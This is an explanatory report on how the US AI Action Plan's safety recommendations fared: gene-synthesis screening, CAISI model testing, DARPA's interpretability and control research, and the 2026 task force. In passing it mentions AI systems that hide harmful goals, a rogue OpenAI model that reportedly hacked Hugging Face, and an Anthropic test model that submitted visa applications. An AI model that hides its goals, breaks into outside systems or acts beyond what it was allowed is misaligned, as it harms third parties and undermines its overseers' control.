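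America's AI Action Plan also recommends that OSTP bring government and industry together to design a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. Without shared data, a buyer turned away by one company can try another, or split an order among several companies so that none sees the whole order. The objective's last recommendation, on keeping national-security evaluations up to date, repeats a bullet from the page on frontier models word for word.

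### The order of 5 May on biological research

Much of this was already policy. On 5 May 2025, while agencies were reviewing the draft plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) presents the order mainly as a response to gain-of-function research, which makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. One day before Biden's policy on such research was due to take effect, Trump told OSTP to revise or replace it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

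Trump also gave OSTP 90 days, until 3 August, to revise or replace the 2024 screening framework. The full text, in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order*, calls for screening that is "comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable". Under the order, an institution that breaks the rules can lose its current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for life-science grants for up to five years. Grant recipients must also agree that compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them, which makes it easier to sue them for false claims. These penalties fall on the laboratories that buy DNA. A supplier with no federal grant would lose customers if the government found that it did not screen, but that would require someone to check.

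The order is binding, and it came 11 weeks before the plan. The plan mainly adds the data-sharing scheme and a connection to AI, which the order does not mention. The plan is narrower in one respect, because its requirement applies only to institutions with federal research money. In the order, Trump gave OSTP 180 days to produce a strategy that included screening for buyers without federal funding, and to propose legislation if the government lacked the necessary powers.

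Biosecurity groups broadly welcomed the order. Weathers (2025) called the order "bold" and advised OSTP on the new rules in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. In *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise*, NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, found crucial gaps in the order and feared that it would also threaten research that protects Americans from disease.

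Others want a law that covers every buyer. The *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, published in the biotechnology magazine GEN, asks legislators to make screening compulsory and require companies to keep records. Its supporters include AI sceptics, safety organisations and the heads of major AI labs. A rule tied to grants is limited because a malicious buyer may have no grant to lose.

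### No duties for developers, and a shorter list of risks

The plan does not replace the reporting duty in Biden's revoked order or require models to be tested before release. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents, classifies the plan as applying mainly to government, not the private sector. Anthropic had wanted the government to require tests if evidence of critical risks emerged, but the plan includes no such provision. Kratsios complained to CSIS that Biden's order had set "very weird, arbitrary limits" on testing before release.

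The plan also leaves developers free to publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and modify it. It describes open models as useful to start-ups, researchers and American influence abroad. It does not address what should happen if CAISI finds that a model about to be released openly could help someone build a weapon.

The plan reverses earlier policy on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from 2023. NIST would remove references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change. This recommendation appears under an objective on free speech, and Ball's comments to The Cognitive Revolution help explain it. He believes social media companies often used fact-checking and misinformation analysis to suppress right-wing views. The plan still treats some false content as a serious problem, and calls for giving courts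 better ways to detect fake evidence made with AI. It also treats political bias as a defect, and recommends that the government buy large language models only from developers who keep them free of "top-down ideological bias".

### Kratsios and Ball on AI risk

Kratsios told CSIS that the government has an important responsibility to evaluate weapons risks, but that this must not become "the dominant driving force" of AI policy. He thinks the Biden administration made almost all of its decisions out of fear, and he called it "manically obsessed with existential risk". The plan covers weapons risks alongside some 90 other things, which he thinks is the right proportion.

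His account of Biden's policy is exaggerated. Ball told Statecraft that the Biden administration had issued a 30-page order on using federal land for AI infrastructure, which suggests it was not interested only in risk. Kratsios used the term "existential risk" when answering a question about weapons and biosecurity, but many people also use it for the risk that AI systems themselves might act against human interests. METR's comment had warned that such systems could plausibly develop harmful goals and hide them, but the plan's list of national-security risks omits this possibility.

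Ball takes it more seriously and thinks other conservatives will too. He told The Cognitive Revolution that a year earlier, many of them would have dismissed alignment and loss of control as "lefty doomer stuff". But a conservative who worries that a chatbot is politically biased soon faces alignment questions, such as what values the system has and how anyone can know that it will do what people want. Ball sees a reasonable chance that the Republican Party will become the better long-term home for AI safety.

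His argument is a plausible account of how people might change their minds, but the plan only weakly supports it. The plan calls for tests for political bias and for weapons risks, but never connects either to the wider question of whether a model shares its users' goals. Ball also acknowledged that many Republicans want less regulation on principle, and that some in the administration expected AI to "peter out".

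### Reactions to the safety passages

Ball had expected critics to attack the plan for focusing too much or too little on risk, or for focusing on the wrong risks. He told Statecraft that it was better received than he had feared, although he remembered some press coverage calling it reckless. Nathan Labenz, the host of The Cognitive Revolution, had not voted for Trump but praised the plan's "very prudent investments" in evaluations and interpretability. He added that Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had endorsed the plan on an earlier episode.

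The most detailed praise came on the day of publication from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation. In *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, Bullock (2025) put testing frontier models first and interpretability second. He also welcomed the proposed evaluations ecosystem, and thought that preparing for incidents would make the country more resilient without directly burdening innovation. He liked that the plan leaves states free to pass "prudent laws", although it would steer federal AI money away from states with burdensome rules. But he warned that the plan's value would depend on what agencies did with it.

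Four months later, CNAS (2025) called the plan an "ambitious foundation" but argued that the government still had to get better at managing AI risks, so that officials could detect new dangers, adapt policy quickly and contain serious incidents. CNAS shares Kratsios's dislike of overregulation but disagrees with him about how risk fits into AI policy. It considers good risk management "a prerequisite for" progress, because accidents and lost public trust would set American AI back.

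## August 2025 to December 2026: what became of the safety recommendations

Ball left the government on 11 August 2025, 19 days after the plan was published, so others had to implement it. In his interview with Frazier and colleagues on his last day, he said the plan did not ask agencies to move money between budgets. He had aimed for "things that we think we can credibly deliver", though he accepted there was "execution risk". The safety recommendations are a fair test of whether the plan could be delivered, because most gave modest jobs to existing offices.

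### Why Ball left

Ball thought he could do an extraordinary job of drafting the plan but only a B-plus job of implementing it, and he did not consider that good enough for the White House. Implementation is largely management, which he had done before and had not much enjoyed. Most of his earlier research had been on state and local policy.

He also wanted to argue in public. He told Frazier and colleagues that opinion about AI on the American right was changing quickly, and that a White House official cannot try out ideas the president's senior staff have not agreed to. He was returning to the Foundation for American Innovation as a senior fellow, according to Dille of the trade publication MeriTalk. Kratsios thanked him and wrote that he could now help from outside.

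### Kratsios's account in January 2026

Kratsios, whose office coordinated the agencies' work on the plan, appeared before the research subcommittee of the House science committee on 14 January 2026. His written statement, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), said the administration had "moved from strategy to execution". His examples were deregulation, energy for data centres, exports of American AI, and the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific research with AI. The statement did not mention safety, evaluations or biosecurity. It called the plan's third pillar "International Partnerships", although the plan's own title for it includes the word "security".

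A statement of two or three pages cannot cover 90 recommendations, so these omissions are better evidence of Kratsios's priorities than of agencies' progress. The subcommittee's members did ask about safety, and the transcript, Lima-Strong's *OSTP Director Kratsios Testifies on Trump AI Action Plan* (2026), includes his answers. He complained of an "unfortunate overemphasis on the evaluation of a small handful of frontier models". He expects most businesses to use smaller models adapted to their own data, so he wanted NIST to develop methods for testing any model, whether in finance, health or farming. He is probably right about businesses, but dangerous abilities are likely to appear first in the most capable models, which is why the plan has CAISI test them.

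George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. Kratsios said that the government should fund researchers who study the problem, but that regulating "hypothetical harms" could do more harm than good.

### What agencies delivered

The interpretability programme is partly done. By June 2026 DARPA had a programme called AI Forge, and DARPA (2026) quotes the plan's recommendation as the source of its three subjects: interpretability, AI control and adversarial robustness. To avoid duplicating companies' research, DARPA will focus on long-term questions specific to national security. It hopes to reduce the risk of such research enough for frontier developers to invest in it themselves, which is close to what Ball had expected. But 11 months after the plan came out, DARPA was still describing the work in the future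 tense, so the programme has had little time to produce results.

The action plan also recommended that OSTP give these subjects priority in a new National AI R&D Strategic Plan, which guides federal research spending. The strategic plan's status is unknown. The House Science Committee's briefing paper for the January hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), lists only one step towards it, a request for comments in April 2025, three months before the action plan came out.

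NIST had apparently not revised its AI Risk Management Framework by January 2026, and whether it has done so since is unknown. When Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, asked about the revision, Kratsios said his "hope" was to depoliticise NIST, but he did not announce a new text or give a date. The deletions the plan recommended would cost very little, so a lack of money is unlikely to explain the delay.

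The status of the rule on nucleic acid synthesis screening is also unknown. Trump's order of May 2025 set a deadline of 3 August that year for a new framework. The House Science Committee's paper repeats the plan's recommendation but mentions no agency action, only a bill that the committee passed in 2024 and again in 2025. The bill would have NIST support technical standards for screening, which could help settle what "robust" means in the plan. Kratsios did not discuss screening at the hearing, but nobody asked him about it, so his silence is only weak evidence that OSTP had done nothing.

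Part of the evaluations objective is under way. Kratsios told the subcommittee that the National Science Foundation had funded a few AI testbeds and was looking to fund more. It is unclear whether agencies have held the hackathon or the twice-yearly meetings on evaluation, or have changed their procedures for AI incidents.

Of the safety recommendations, those on CAISI's testing have the best record. In the autumn of 2025, CAISI published a report on the national-security implications of DeepSeek's models. Obernolte, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, called the report "strong". Curi (2026), in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook*, reported that the Commerce Department had later reviewed leading American models from Anthropic, OpenAI and, by October 2026, Google. Curi does not name CAISI, but testing models is CAISI's job within the department. The testing recommendations have therefore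 been carried out, at least for the companies that chose to take part.

The plan deserves only some of the credit. According to the House Science Committee, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already told CAISI in June 2025 to evaluate American and foreign systems and sign voluntary agreements with companies. These recommendations were realistic partly because the work had already begun.

### Money and staff

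CAISI did this work on $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. By comparison, the National Science Foundation offered up to $100 million for a network of remotely operated laboratories, which the plan had also recommended.

At another House hearing, in about July 2026, Kratsios agreed that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources". People who can test frontier models earn far more in industry, and he wanted to attract them for short "tours of duty". Obernolte thought CAISI would eventually need close to $100 million a year. His bill to establish CAISI in law provides $20 million. He had proposed an amendment to raise that to $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody could yet know the right figure.

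Some agencies had also lost staff. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who once worked at OSTP, said in January that NIST had dismissed more than 400 employees and that the National Science Foundation had lost over a third of its staff. Kratsios replied that he was not familiar with the dismissals at NIST. Some of these employees may have left before Ball and the agencies settled the plan's text, in which case Ball could have allowed for their departure.

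Ball's claim is therefore only partly right. CAISI did test models within its existing budget, but a year later even Kratsios thought the budget was too small. Two of the cheapest recommendations, the research strategy and the changes to NIST's framework, had shown little progress by January. Both mainly required officials to write or edit a document, so attention from senior officials may have mattered as much as cost.

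### Early access to new models

In 2026 the administration's policy on testing frontier models went beyond the plan. In May, Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to give the government access to their models before release. Officials would have 30 days to assess a model's capabilities and security risks, according to The Next Web's *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*, which credits Krishnan with helping to broker the agreement. The plan had called for tests "in partnership" with developers but did not specify when. Testing before release lets a company fix a problem before an attacker can use the model.

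On 2 June Trump signed an executive order called "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", which is listed on the government's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*. In it he asked companies to share previews of powerful new models with the government before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The order gives officials no power to approve or block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Tech Times attributes the 30-day review period to the order, while The Next Web attributes it to the May agreements. Perhaps Trump extended the terms of those agreements to other developers.

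The order gave early access the president's formal backing and led to a common testing framework, due by 1 August. But it focuses on models that are good at hacking, while the plan also covered biological and other weapons.

Officials had more reason to worry about hacking that summer. FedScoop reported that in the week of Kratsios's second hearing, OpenAI revealed that a rogue model of its own had hacked Hugging Face, which provides open-source AI tools. Obernolte called this a "loss of control" and said it showed how urgent CAISI's work was. Six months earlier, Kratsios had warned against regulating hypothetical harms.

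### The unpublished framework

On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the testing framework, but it did not publish the document, the measures it would use or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework tests models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) adds that the benchmarks and the thresholds for models are classified. The framework itself is not, but the White House still would not release it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft.

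There are good reasons to keep the test questions secret, since a developer who knew them could train a model to pass and attackers might learn from them. But these reasons do not apply to basic procedure, such as who runs the tests and what happens when a model does badly. A coalition of groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan argues that secrecy favours the large companies that have read the framework, and points out that the White House largely left out open-source developers.

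Leaving them out could also weaken the framework as a safety measure. A company that runs its own model can restrict it after a bad test result, but a developer cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In principle, the framework adds common tests and thresholds to what had been separate arrangements with companies. CBS News reported that it was still unpublished on 10 September, so outsiders could not judge whether it contained the formal standards for developers that METR had requested.

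The voluntary approach survived a serious dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic. The department had blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Anthropic still reviewed the draft framework, and the Commerce Department still reviewed Anthropic's models.

### The Super Intelligence Force

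On 4 October Trump announced a White House task force on AI (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). He called it the "Super Intelligence Force" because he prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, and is supposed to prevent "overregulation" (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'*).

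Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force and leads it with Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Defense Department. Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that on 15 October they adopted a charter and commissioned a report from the president's council of science advisers. The report will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The AI Action Plan had treated control as a research subject but left it off its list of national-security risks.

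The task force also goes further on incidents than the plan, which would only "encourage" companies to share information. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael is to build a system for AI developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards). The leaders told companies they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Their first case concerned a model Anthropic was testing that had submitted visa applications.

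It is unclear how they would punish a company that kept quiet. Participants in the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. Clayton said the task force was building on an accord that Trump and AI company leaders had signed in September, which Trump called "morally binding".

Members of the administration disagree about how far oversight should go. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, have quietly encouraged some oversight, including the reviews of new models. Sacks and Michael are wary of anything that might slow development or reduce competition. Michael is building a reporting system, though he doubts the case for more regulation.

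Kupor told Curi that fixed rules would rest on "a static set of knowledge" and might soon be obsolete. He and other officials see outside audits reported directly to a company's board as an alternative, because securities law could then put heavy pressure on the company to act. This might work well for risks that threaten a company's value. But securities law protects investors, and some of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who don't own shares.

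The 120 days run until 12 February 2027, so the task force's conclusions were not yet due in December 2026.

### Did the departures matter?

Krishnan left the White House at the end of June 2026. According to The Next Web, he planned to start an AI policy institution and keep advising the White House from outside. Republic World's *Who Is Dean Ball?* reported that Ball was due to join OpenAI on 6 July to lead a new team, Strategic Futures, which would help the company's leaders shape frontier AI policy.

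Kratsios was still director of OSTP at the hearing in about July 2026. The Next Web was still calling Sacks the AI and crypto czar in June, but by October Curi was calling Clayton the "new AI czar" and mentioned Sacks without a title. Sacks still had influence, but it is unclear whether he held a formal post.

Krishnan's departure had no visible effect on the testing framework, which officials finished on time a month later. The effect of Ball's departure is harder to judge. Besides his job at OSTP, he had advised the National Science Foundation on AI and co-chaired the government's subcommittee on machine learning and AI, according to Republic World. Those posts would have helped him press for the research strategy and the interpretability programme. But Kratsios, who stayed, also had the authority to press for them. There is no direct evidence that either project slowed because Ball left.

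Control over AI policy also moved away from the people responsible for the plan. None of the four officials Trump chose to lead the task force in October 2026 had signed the plan, and none worked at OSTP.
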